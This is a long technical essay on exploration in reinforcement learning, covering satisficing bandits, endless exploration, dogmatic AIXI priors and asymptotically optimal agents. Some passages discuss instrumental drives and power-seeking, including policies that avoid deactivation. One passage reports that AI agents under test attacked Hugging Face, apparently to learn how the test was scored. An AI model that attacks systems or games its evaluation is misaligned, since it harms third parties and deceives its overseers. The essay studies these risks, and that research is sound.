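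The regret bounds don't cover this case, because they average over environments drawn from the agent's own prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that, for posterior sampling, an average guarantee allows poor performance in some hard environments even when the prior is right. Russo and Van Roy tested one wrong model, in a simulated choice among 400 advertisements whose rewards depended partly on two shared features. Over 50 rounds, a satisficing agent with the correct model earned 1.21 per round. One that wrongly treated the advertisements as unrelated earned 0.79, still more than the 0.67 that Thompson sampling earned with the correct model.

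Some methods dispense with the prior, but then the designer has to say what reward is good enough. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for a while, picks at random one of the arms it pulled, and tests that arm with repeated pulls. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) analyses a simpler rule, in which the agent pulls the arm with the highest value of

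(share of pulls so far) × (average reward so far − S)

where S is the satisfactory level. If every arm falls short of S, all the scores are negative, and the agent turns to arms it has neglected. Once an arm exceeds S, pulling it raises its score further, so the agent tends to stay with it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that total regret stays finite if S has its optimal value.

Choosing that value requires knowing something about the rewards. If two arms have success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, a level of 0.75 leads the agent to the better arm. At 0.5, both arms are satisfactory, and the agent may stay with the worse one forever. At 1, neither arm is satisfactory, and the rule becomes Kelly's fewest-failures rule, which never stops exploring.

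## Tasks in which useful information never runs out

The agent that searched forever for an arm yielding at least 0.95 had a wrong prior, since no such arm existed. An agent with a correct prior can also have good reason never to stop exploring. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) construct such a problem in *Exploration Unbound*.

### Guessing an endless sequence

A geometry teacher pays a student for knowing the digits of π. Each day the student offers a sequence of any length. The teacher pays a reward if every digit is right, and the student pays a penalty if any digit is wrong. Both amounts grow with the length of the sequence. The student can repeat the digits they already know for a sure reward, or add a guess at the next one.

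The formal version replaces π with an unknown, endless sequence of whole numbers, which I'll go on calling digits. Each guess at the next digit has the same chance of being right, however many guesses have already failed. Two known quantities define the problem: the factor α by which each further digit multiplies the reward, and the average number of guesses τ that it takes to find a digit. Take α = 2, τ = 4 and a discount factor of 0.9. For a student who knows k digits:

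- repeating them pays 2^k
- a correct guess at the next digit pays twice that
- a wrong guess costs (α + 1) / (τ − 1) × α^k, which here is 2^k, exactly what the known digits would have paid

A guess succeeds with probability 1/4, so its average immediate reward is −2^k / 4. Finding a digit takes three wrong guesses on average, which lose 3 × 2^k, and the first correct answer gains only 2 × 2^k. The student has to repeat the new answer at least once for the average total reward to be positive.

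### No best time to stop

If the student plans to learn N digits, one at a time, and then repeat them forever, its expected discounted return is 2 + 8 × (18/13)^N.

| Digits learned before stopping | Daily reward afterwards | Expected discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 209 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5,368 |

Waiting for a digit multiplies the discounted value of everything after it by 9/13 on average, but learning the digit doubles the reward. Each additional digit therefore multiplies the expected discounted reward by 18/13, which is more than 1, so the student would always do better to learn one more.

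Perfect information was worth at most 20 in the 50/100 gamble, but here its value has no upper limit. The value of the next piece of information also rises as the student learns. Being told the next digit for free would be worth at least 10 in discounted return at the start, and at least 10,240 once the student knew ten digits.

These expected returns depend heavily on unlikely outcomes. If the game ends each day with probability one minus the discount factor, a student who aims for ten digits has a 2.5% chance of finding them all and having another day to use them. For twenty digits, the chance is about 0.06%. A student who prefers a good chance of a modest profit should stop early or never begin, but the theory assumes the student cares only about the average return. Arumugam and colleagues note that philosophers have long studied the paradoxes that unbounded rewards produce.

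### Neither always exploring nor stopping

Some policies in this problem have an infinite expected return, so the usual definition of an optimal policy can't rank them. Arumugam and colleagues compare expected returns up to a fixed horizon and then let the horizon grow. A policy is optimal in their sense if, against every rival, the difference in expected return does not stay below zero by any fixed amount, or keep returning there, as the horizon grows. They prove two theorems about it:

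- An agent that always explores is never optimal.
- An agent that stops exploring is never optimal.

The table shows why stopping fails. Always exploring fails because every guess has a negative average reward, and the losses grow with the number of digits known. After 50 days, a student who has only guessed has an expected discounted return of about −720, while one who has never guessed has almost 10. A student who follows the reasoning that rules out each stopping point every day therefore does worse than one who does nothing.

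The student can avoid both mistakes by repeating each new answer once before it searches for the next digit. Its expected discounted return then grows without limit, so over a long enough horizon it overtakes every student that stops after a fixed number of digits. The theorems show that an optimal policy would have to keep searching for digits and repeating answers, but they do not show that such a policy exists.

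Arumugam and colleagues conclude that the agent has to randomise. This is true if it chooses based only on which digits it knows and which guesses have failed, because without randomising it can get stuck on a known answer, as earlier agents did on a known arm. An agent that also counts its repetitions does not need to randomise.

A third theorem is too strong. It states that for every finite horizon, without discounting, some policy that mixes exploring and exploiting at random in every round does at least as well as any other policy. But on the last day, a guess loses 2^k / 4 on average and repeating the known digits earns 2^k, so a student who knows it is the last day should never guess. The proof compares only policies that repeat each new answer a set number of times before searching again.

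The best-known number from the paper is a conjecture about this restricted family. Arumugam and colleagues expect the probability of exploiting to approach (α + 1) / (α + τ) as the horizon grows, which is 50% here. They outline a proof in which the best number of repetitions approaches two. With two repetitions, the student gives each answer three times, counting the guess that found it, and makes three wrong guesses before it finds the next digit. The three correct answers gain exactly as much as the three wrong guesses lose, so all of the student's gains go to further search. The 50% counts the successful guess as exploitation. If it counts as exploration, the student explores on two-thirds of its days.

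The paper is also slightly inconsistent about how much patience is required. Its general condition, τ < γ(α − 1) / (2(1 − γ)), requires a discount factor above 8/9 (about 0.889) for these numbers, but Arumugam and colleagues say that 0.85 is enough. A discount factor of 0.85 does satisfy the inequalities that their proofs rely on, the strictest of which needs about 0.845, so the stated condition seems stricter than necessary. A discount factor of 0.9 satisfies both the stated condition and those inequalities.

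However, the student needs some patience to start learning at all. As with the Gittins index, a more patient agent will give up more for information. If the student's discount factor is below 5/6, the best plan among those that learn some number of digits and then stop is to learn none.

### How fast the reward has to grow

Arumugam and colleagues attribute endless exploration to an infinite number of actions combined with unbounded rewards. An infinite number of actions is not enough by itself. They point out that in the earlier literature on bandits with infinitely many arms, bounded rewards guarantee an optimal policy that eventually exploits. For example, the Bayes-optimal agent in the previous section had unlimited arms to search but stopped at the first one that yielded at least 10/11.

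Unbounded rewards are not enough to keep information useful forever either. If a wrong guess instead costs only that day's pay, and each digit takes an average of four guesses, the next digit is worth finding when it raises daily pay by a fraction greater than 3 × (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This threshold is 30% for γ = 0.9 and 3% for γ = 0.99. The table applies this test to three pay scales.

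| Daily pay for k correct digits | Stops after, at γ = 0.9 | Stops after, at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × (1 − 1/2^k), which never reaches 100 | 2 digits | 5 digits |
| k, which has no limit | 4 digits | 34 digits |
| 2^k, which has no limit | never | never |

On the second scale, the student's pay could grow without limit, but the student still stops guessing because each new digit raises its pay by a smaller percentage, while each day spent guessing loses it a full day's pay. Exploration continues forever only if discoveries keep raising the reward in proportion to what the agent gives up to make them. This can't happen when the reward has a limit, because a quantity that keeps growing by a fixed percentage eventually exceeds any limit.

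The student also needs to be able to learn the digits in order. If it had to guess a long sequence at once, the number of attempts needed would grow far faster than the reward. Arumugam and colleagues show the difference in a small experiment with the first two digits of π, where there are 100 possible answers. Thompson sampling, which guesses only complete answers that might be the best, needs up to 90 rounds. A version that uses rate-distortion theory to target one digit at a time needs at most 20.

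They suggest that language models face a similar problem. A model can give an enormous number of responses to any prompt, and they argue that putting an upper limit on the reward means claiming to know the limit of human satisfaction. On this view, a system that always gives its best response so far forgoes improvement, and should try new responses at a steady rate.

The reward scales above make this argument less convincing. Even if human satisfaction has no limit, experimenting at a steady rate is worthwhile only if similar amounts of search keep raising the response's value by similar proportions. Arumugam and colleagues offer no evidence of this, and it seems unlikely for most prompts. The argument is stronger for tasks that change over time, because they can keep supplying useful information even if their rewards are bounded.

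### Checking a finished task

An agent with a finite goal can also go on collecting information forever if it can never be certain that it has reached the goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophical paper on what highly intelligent artificial agents would be motivated to do, gives the standard example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can test whether they meet the specification, and then test again in case the first test was mistaken. Each test adds much less than the one before, but Bostrom argues that the agent will continue as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

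Suppose an agent has finished a task and thinks there is a 0.001 chance that the task failed. Success is worth 1,000,000, and each check subtracts 5 from that value. If the task failed, each check has a 90% chance of detecting the failure, independently of the other checks. Checks never raise false alarms, and repairing a detected failure subtracts nothing.

The first check finds a failure with probability 0.0009, so it is worth 900. If it finds nothing, the chance of failure drops to about 0.0001 and the next check is worth 90. The third is worth 9. The fourth would be worth 0.9, which is less than it costs, so the agent stops after three.

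| Check | Chance of failure beforehand | Value if success is worth 1,000,000 | Value if success is worth 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 900,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 90,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 9,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 million | 0.9 | 900 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 million | 0.09 | 90 |
| 6 | 1 in 100 million | 0.009 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0009 | 0.9 |

If the stakes are 1,000 times higher, the agent makes six checks instead of three and spends 30 instead of 15. The number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the stakes, but the most the agent would pay for a check grows in proportion to them. It would now pay up to 900,000 for the first one. A designer who counts the agent's checks would see little change, even though the agent has become willing to take far more expensive measures.

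If checks are free, the agent never has a reason to stop, because each check is worth a tenth as much as the one before but is always worth something. At any positive price, the agent eventually has a reason to stop, and cutting that price tenfold adds only one check.

The result also holds only if the checks' errors are independent. If every check misses the same 10% of failures, a second check of the same kind is worth nothing. A perfect test of a different kind would still be worth 100 at the original stakes, so the agent has a reason to look for new methods of checking.

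Delay can give an agent a reason to stop checking even when checks have no other downside. Suppose the agent gets its reward only when it hands over the finished work, and each check postpones this by one step. With a discount factor of 0.9999, each delay reduces the reward's value by 100, so the agent checks once and hands over the work. The paperclip agent has no such reason to stop if its utility depends only on whether 32 good paperclips exist in the end.

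### Information as an instrumental goal

The paperclip example belongs to a wider argument that agents with very different goals will share some subgoals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these subgoals drives and defined them as tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. In a 2008 talk, he argued that an AI system able to modify itself would first want to model itself carefully and clarify its own goals, because a mistake in changing them would affect all its later behavior (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the transcript). As in the checking example, the first check is more valuable because a mistake would be permanent. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that these subgoals arise because most goals require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow a better outcome.

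Bostrom claims that agents will tend to value many kinds of information as a means to their goals. He uses Howard's definition of the value of information and accepts that this value has limits. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and one that has to spend time or memory on knowledge may prefer to have less. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

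He also notes that the formula makes two simplifying assumptions: that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake, and that other agents can't see what it knows. If they can, they may treat the agent differently once it learns something, and the information can then do harm.

With these qualifications the claim is hard to dispute, but it is also weak. Good's theorem already implies that an agent with almost any goal will accept free and relevant information. The theorem doesn't determine how much information an agent will seek or what it will give up to get it. The student with doubling rewards and the agent with a finished task both value information instrumentally, but the student searches forever, while the agent makes three checks when each one subtracts 5 from its payoff. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing its remaining uncertainty, the stakes and what it must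 give up for information, and the general claim doesn't specify any of these.

Bostrom anticipates the objection that costs will end the search. He argues that the cost of acquiring resources will keep falling as technology matures, so a superintelligent agent might go on improving its plans and safeguards indefinitely, even with steeply diminishing returns. This follows only if costs fall at least as fast as benefits. In the example, the value of a check falls by a factor of ten each time. If the cost halves each time, the agent makes four checks instead of three. It continues indefinitely only if the cost also falls by at least a factor of ten each time.

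A bounded goal, the other obvious reply, works less well than one might expect because it removes the competing use for resources that would otherwise discourage testing. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has to divert resources from making them whenever it runs another test. Once an agent that wants exactly 32 has made them, it has no other use for its resources, so it gives up nothing by using them for more tests.

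Limiting the confidence the agent requires is more effective. If a 99.9% chance of success is good enough, the agent in the checking example has no reason to make even the first check. A designer can also penalize the agent for using resources, and the table suggests that a small penalty would end the checking quickly. But the penalty deters only the harms it covers, as the earlier example of the bribed official showed.

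The mathematical support for these arguments mostly concerns resources and power. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to formalise them. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that in a range of Markov decision processes, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. These policies are optimal for a known environment, where the agent has nothing to learn, so the theorem can't show that most goals favour seeking information. Keeping options open does make later information more useful, because an observation has value only if the agent can still act on it.

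The information an agent most needs may be something its designers never meant it to investigate. For example, if an agent's reward comes from a test, learning how the test is scored can be worth more to it than learning about the task. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. The outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

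## Wrong priors: agents that stop exploring because of a false belief

An agent can stop exploring far too early because it wrongly believes that exploring would ruin it. A Bayes-optimal agent that stops early loses little on average if its prior is correct, but that average doesn't apply if the prior is wrong. The mistake can be permanent, because an agent that avoids an option never gets the evidence that the option is safe.

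### An agent that rules nothing out

One defence against a wrong prior is to give every possibility some probability. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has a prior that covers every environment a computer program could simulate. An environment whose shortest program is k bits long gets a weight of 2^(−k), so simpler environments start out more probable. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of a very capable learner. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, although other agents may do better in particular environments.

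The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, the choice of language hardly matters, because it changes the limit on the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. In one of their constructions, AIXI has a fixed lifetime and believes that a fresh, hidden coin toss at each step decides which of its two actions has which effect. It therefore has no reason to prefer any policy to any other.

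### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's second construction is a prior they call dogmatic. They prove that for any computable policy and any threshold ε above zero, some such prior makes AIXI follow the policy for as long as the policy's value stays above ε. This prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability. The value here is the expected discounted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and computed from an ordinary prior updated on everything the agent has seen.

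Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a cleaner version of the proof:

1. For each environment, construct a twin. The twin behaves identically while the agent follows the policy, and pays nothing for ever once the agent departs from it.
2. Give the original environments a share ε of the total probability and the twins the other 1 − ε, with each twin weighted in proportion to its original.
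3. While the agent follows the policy, an environment and its twin assign the same probability to every observation. Bayes' rule therefore raises or lowers their weights together, and the twins' share stays at 1 − ε.
4. If the agent departs, the twins pay nothing and the originals pay at most 1, so departing is worth at most ε. Following the policy is worth as much in a twin as in its original. If that value is above ε, following the policy is the only optimal choice.

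With ε = 0.01, AIXI departs from the policy only if it expects the policy to earn less than about 1% of the maximum. The policy can be very bad. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would earn 1/2.

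An agent that cared only about the next reward would escape in this task, because whenever it expected the policy's next guess to be wrong, it would expect to lose no reward by disobeying. Patience made the agents in earlier sections explore more, but here it keeps the agent obedient, because a patient agent also weighs the future rewards it might forfeit.

Leike and Hutter made this prior harmful on purpose, and they call the programming language behind it unnatural. But for ε = 0.001, descriptions of ordinary environments need to be only 10 bits longer in that language than in the standard one.

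### A small version

Suppose an agent can obey or break a rule. Obeying gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The agent believes that breaking the rule once has a 0.4 probability of giving 1 per step forever and a 0.6 probability of giving nothing forever. In fact, breaking the rule always gives 1 per step forever.

With a discount factor of 0.99, obeying is worth 50 and breaking the rule is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the agent obeys. An obedient agent gets a reward of exactly 0.5 under both possibilities, so its rewards never change the 0.6 probability. After a million steps the agent still makes the same calculation and earns half of what it could. A higher discount factor doesn't help, because it scales both values equally.

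This agent has stopped exploring without reaching satiation. If it could learn in advance whether the punishment was real, its expected return would be 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, so the answer is worth up to 20 to it. But it can only find out by breaking the rule, which it thinks is too dangerous. We therefore can't conclude that an agent has nothing left to learn just because it has stopped exploring.

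The agent keeps obeying the rule because it believes the punishment for breaking it would be permanent. The last column of the table shows the value of breaking the rule if the agent could go back to obeying after one step without reward.

| Believed probability of punishment | Value of obeying | Value of breaking the rule, permanent punishment | Value of breaking the rule, one step's punishment |
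|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 60 | 79.8 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 69.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 10 | 54.6 |
| 0.995 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.8 |

If the punishment lasts one step, the agent tests the rule unless it is at least 99% sure of being punished. Leike and Hutter note a matching exception to their result. The Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best attainable value if the agent considers only Markov decision processes in which it can always get from any state to any other, and if it plans further and further ahead as time passes. An agent with a fixed discount factor doesn't meet the second condition.

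Milder pessimism can also stop exploration. In the medical example, the agent gave up the new treatment after a single failure. If its prior had been equivalent to having already seen that failure, it would never have tried the treatment. An equally large error toward optimism corrects itself. An agent whose prior is equivalent to one earlier success tries the treatment and returns to the familiar one if the first two patients don't recover.

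### Why a grain of truth is not enough

The agent that obeyed the rule gave the true world a probability of 0.4 throughout, so it never ruled out the truth. Theorists say such a prior contains a grain of truth. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, state the standard guarantee that with such a prior, a Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Leike and Hutter explain that for AIXI, this guarantee covers only the actions it takes. The obedient agent therefore predicts its reward of 0.5 perfectly but remains wrong about the actions it avoids.

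Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, remark informally that a grain of truth is sufficient over a very long horizon, because Bayesian algorithms should converge to the optimal policy. This is too general, since the obedient agent is Bayesian and never converges to it. The remark better describes Thompson sampling, which would break the rule with probability 0.4 each time it drew a possible world. Leike proves that a version of Thompson sampling approaches the best attainable value in every environment of a countable class that its prior covers. This version draws a new environment only once per planning period, so that it follows each plan through.

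### How much a slightly wrong prior loses

A dogmatic prior with a small ε is about as wrong as a prior can be. The main result of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns smaller errors. They measure the distance d between two priors by the largest difference in the probability that the priors give to any event, a quantity called total variation distance. They then compare Thompson sampling using the wrong prior with Thompson sampling using the right one, on bandits drawn from the right one. Over H rounds, the expected rewards differ by at most

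2 × H² × d × B

where B is the largest gap between the best and worst arms' average rewards that the right prior allows. The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms or the form of the priors.

The bound grows with the square of H because two effects each grow with H. The wrong prior changes the agent's choice in any one round with probability at most 2d, so the chance that its history differs at all after H rounds is at most 2dH. If it does differ, the agent can lose up to B in each of the H rounds.

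With B = 1, ten rounds and d = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With 100 rounds the bound is 200, which is more than the agent could earn. The bound is informative only when d is below 1/(2H). Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about H² × d / 2, using far more arms than rounds and a very small d, so any general bound must grow with the square of H.

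They extend the bound to any rule whose choice probabilities change by at most n times as much as its posterior does, with the bound multiplied by n. For Thompson sampling n is 1. For a knowledge gradient that the agent estimates from random samples, n is

number of arms × k₁ × (2k₂ + 3)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of samples at its two stages. With 20 arms and ten samples at each stage, n is 4,600, and over ten rounds the bound is informative only if d is below about 1 in 92,000. The exact knowledge gradient falls outside the result. It always takes the arm with the highest score, so when two scores are nearly tied an arbitrarily small change in the prior can switch its choice.

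However, a switch of this kind need not lose much reward, and the loss has a tighter bound for the Bayes-optimal agent. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, changing the prior by d changes any policy's expected return by at most d × H. The policy that looks best under the wrong prior is therefore at most 2 × d × H worse than the best policy under the right prior.

The rule example shows that a small error in the prior can stop an agent from exploring at all, yet cause only a small average loss. Suppose the right probability of punishment is 0.49 and the agent believes it is 0.51. The agent should break the rule but never does. Its average loss is only 0.01 per step, because breaking the rule was barely worth the risk. In the world without a punishment, however, the same agent loses 0.5 per step.

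### When the truth is not among the possibilities

Unlike the priors discussed so far, a misspecified model class gives the truth no probability, so more evidence may not help even if the agent can observe everything. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a set of one or more models and need not settle within that set. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the posterior concentrates near the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which are roughly the ones that predict the data best.

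Suppose an agent is certain that a slot machine pays 1 either 25% or 75% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. In each round it can play the machine or take a sure 0.7, and it sees the machine's result whichever it chooses. Each win triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each loss divides them by three.

If the true rate is 60%, wins will typically outnumber losses by about 20 after 100 rounds, and the agent's odds in favor of 75% will be about 3.5 billion to 1. It plays the machine from then on and loses 0.1 per round. It calculates that further information is worth nothing, so it has reached satiation with a false belief. Its records show a win rate of 60%, but that rate isn't among its hypotheses. A forced trial would correct the obedient agent's belief, but it wouldn't help this agent, which already has plenty of data.

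If the true rate is 50%, both candidates fit equally well. After 100 rounds the gap between wins and losses averages about 8, so the agent will typically favour one candidate by thousands to one. But the gap is certain to return to zero and reverse repeatedly, and the agent keeps switching between the candidates.

When the agent's actions determine what it sees, misspecification can also keep information valuable forever. Suppose two arms each pay half the time, but the agent is sure that one pays 80% of the time and the other 40%, and doesn't know which is which. While it pulls the first arm, it sees a win rate of about 50%, which is closer to 40% than 80%, so it comes to favour the second. The same thing happens there and it switches back, never staying sure for long which arm is better. Whenever it thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, it expects to win 60% of the time with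 either arm, and 80% if it could learn which is better. It would therefore give up some reward for another test, however many it had already run. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, point out that the actions of such learners sometimes fail to converge.

A learner can also keep seeing new structure in noise. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted standard regression models, which assume that the noise is equally large everywhere, to simulated data whose noise varied in size. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models. The learner did not choose its own data, so the experiment doesn't show endless exploration, but an agent relying on such a posterior could easily keep collecting data to estimate effects that did not exist.

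Agents therefore stop exploring too early mainly because they undervalue what they haven't tried. An agent searches endlessly when its model keeps predicting higher rewards than exist and gives it no way to learn from failing to find them. The agent that searched for an arm with a reward of 0.95, when none exceeded 0.9, had such a model.

### Forced exploration

The most direct remedy for early stopping is to make the agent sometimes act against its own calculation. Breaking the rule once would have corrected the obedient agent's belief. Leike describes BayesExp, an agent proposed by Tor Lattimore in 2013 that does this systematically. It calculates how much information it could gain over its planning period. If the amount exceeds a threshold, it spends the whole period gaining information, and otherwise it maximises reward for one step. The threshold falls towards zero over time, and since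 breaking the rule would reveal 0.97 bits, BayesExp would break it as soon as the threshold fell below that.

Whatever prior BayesExp starts with, its average shortfall from the best attainable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment. But it gets this guarantee by seeking information for its own sake, even when it calculates that the information is not worth having, so it would incur the punishment if the punishment were real.

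Exploration can instead come from someone who knows which risks are safe. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) deliberately use the mechanism of the dogmatic prior. Their agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for large negative rewards. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it avoids novelty because it could lose far more than it could gain. At random moments it hands control for a stretch of steps to a trusted mentor, which may be a person or another program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times.

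This repairs only the false beliefs that some mentor's behavior would expose. If no mentor ever breaks the rule, the agent never learns that breaking it is safe. The exploration also fades slowly. At step t the agent hands control to a mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, mentors would be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about 4% around the trillionth.

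### Better priors

Nobody has found a prior that is safe in general. Leike and Hutter hoped that a natural choice of programming language would exclude the dogmatic prior, but the most serious attempt to define a natural choice, by Markus Müller in 2010, ended in a proof that his definition picks out no language.

Grünwald and van Ommen propose SafeBayes as a remedy for overconfidence. It raises the probability that each model gives the data to a power learned from the data, often well below 1, so that evidence counts for less. Their results on the regression problem were encouraging. Bervoets, Faure and Renou also argue that a single learner may gain by departing from Bayes' rule when no candidate model is exactly right. Neither idea would help the obedient agent. Its two hypotheses agree on the probability of every observation, and raising equal probabilities to the same power leaves them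 equal.

A designer who has many similar tasks can estimate the prior from them. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for arms that succeed or fail, with independent priors of a standard form, the number of tasks required grows roughly as (number of arms / d)², where d is the distance the designer will accept between the estimated and true priors. Under their bound for Thompson sampling, d must be inversely proportional to the horizon to keep the bound on loss at a fixed share of the return, so the number of tasks also grows with the square of the horizon.

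In one of their simulations, each task lasted ten rounds and had six arms in two groups, with rewards strongly correlated within each group. After 5,000 practice tasks, Thompson sampling with a learned prior performed about as well as with the correct prior. A version that learned the arms' average rewards but assumed the arms were unrelated still performed much worse.

Another simulation had 16 possible tasks and 20 arms, four of which never gave the highest reward but quickly identified the task. Under the true prior, four of the tasks had a combined probability of 90%. A knowledge-gradient agent that wrongly considered all 16 tasks equally likely still began with an identifying arm. It divided its first pulls among all four of these arms, while a knowledge-gradient agent with the correct prior almost always chose the most useful one. Thompson sampling with the correct prior did much worse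 than the knowledge-gradient agent with the wrong prior. The decision rule therefore mattered more than the error in the prior, probably because the wrong prior was too even and didn't make any option look hopeless.

Learning a prior still requires forced exploration. In most of these methods, the agent pulled arms at random or on a fixed schedule during the practice tasks, regardless of what it believed about them. If it had chosen by expected reward from the start, it could have avoided the same arms in every task and learned nothing about them.

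## The agent that must try everything, and the danger of guaranteed learning

Forcing the obedient agent to break the rule once would have doubled its reward if the punishment was imaginary, but left it with nothing forever if the punishment was real. A designer who wants an agent to eventually act as well as possible in every environment, whatever its prior, has to accept this kind of risk repeatedly.

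### What the guarantee promises

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of the guarantee. Both concern the gap between the value of the agent's policy from its current position and the best value attainable from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment of a class, here all environments that a computer program could simulate. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero in each of these environments, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

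The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" still counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable in environments with traps. Regret is a stricter standard because it compares the agent with the best it could have done from the beginning. Leike notes that, because of traps, no agent can be guaranteed to bring its average regret to zero in every environment.

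No deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in every environment in the class. In Lattimore and Hutter's proof, one action gives a reward of 1/2 and another gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of the second action. But in another environment, which this agent can't distinguish from the first, a long enough run of that action leads to a reward of 1 forever, and the agent never finds it.

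An agent that acts partly at random can avoid this, because its probability of exploring can shrink to zero while it still explores infinitely often. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t, it explores about 14 times in the first million steps and 28 times in the first trillion. But this schedule is too weak in general. If the agent can learn something by exploring only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then after step 512 the chance that it ever explores at another of these steps is below 0.2%.

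Three agents have more elaborate schedules that work:

- **Thompson sampling over environments**, in the version described earlier that follows each plan through, is weakly optimal. If the environment it draws promises a reward that doesn't exist, following the plan exposes the error, so the agent tests bad policies less and less often.
- **BayesExp**, the forced explorer from the last section, is also weakly optimal. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn and its exploratory periods become rarer.
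- **Inq**, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is strongly optimal if the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced it.

Inq plans "expeditions" of every length, each chosen to learn as much as possible about its environment. At each step, it takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). The limit is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for a two-step one. The agent doesn't commit to finishing an expedition, so to complete a two-step one it has to pick it twice in a row, which has a probability of at most 1/144. If it had to complete every long expedition it began, its expected reward would keep dropping sharply. As the remaining information runs out,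 the probability of exploring shrinks to zero.

No computer can run any of these agents exactly on the full class. For any computable deterministic agent, there is an environment that simulates the agent and gives reward only when the agent's action differs from the simulated one.

### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

Two environments are enough to show the danger. As in the rule example, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The risky action is now pulling a lever, which permanently raises the reward to 1 per step in the first environment and destroys the agent in the second. Only pulling the lever reveals which environment the agent is in. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually pull the lever in the first environment. The second looks the same until then, so the agent pulls the lever there too.

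Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general result. For a strongly optimal agent in an environment that meets one condition, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability, such as 1%. The result is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent, where the event either happens or no longer remains accessible in a lasting share of steps.

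The condition, called the No Heaven Assumption, is that the agent's value never approaches the maximum. The environment may still give the highest reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't give it for almost all of the agent's horizon. An agent that could count on near-maximal reward forever wouldn't need to try anything else. The three agents above explore in the same dangerous way even if the assumption fails.

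The proof is easiest to follow for a single action:

1. Pick an action that the agent keeps getting the chance to take, such as pulling a particular lever, and suppose that it takes this action only five times.
2. Construct a second environment that behaves identically until the sixth pull and then pays the maximum reward forever. A program can simulate this environment, so it belongs to the class.
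3. The agent never makes the sixth pull, so it has the same history in both environments. In the second, one more pull would be worth 1, while the agent's own value stays below 1. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.
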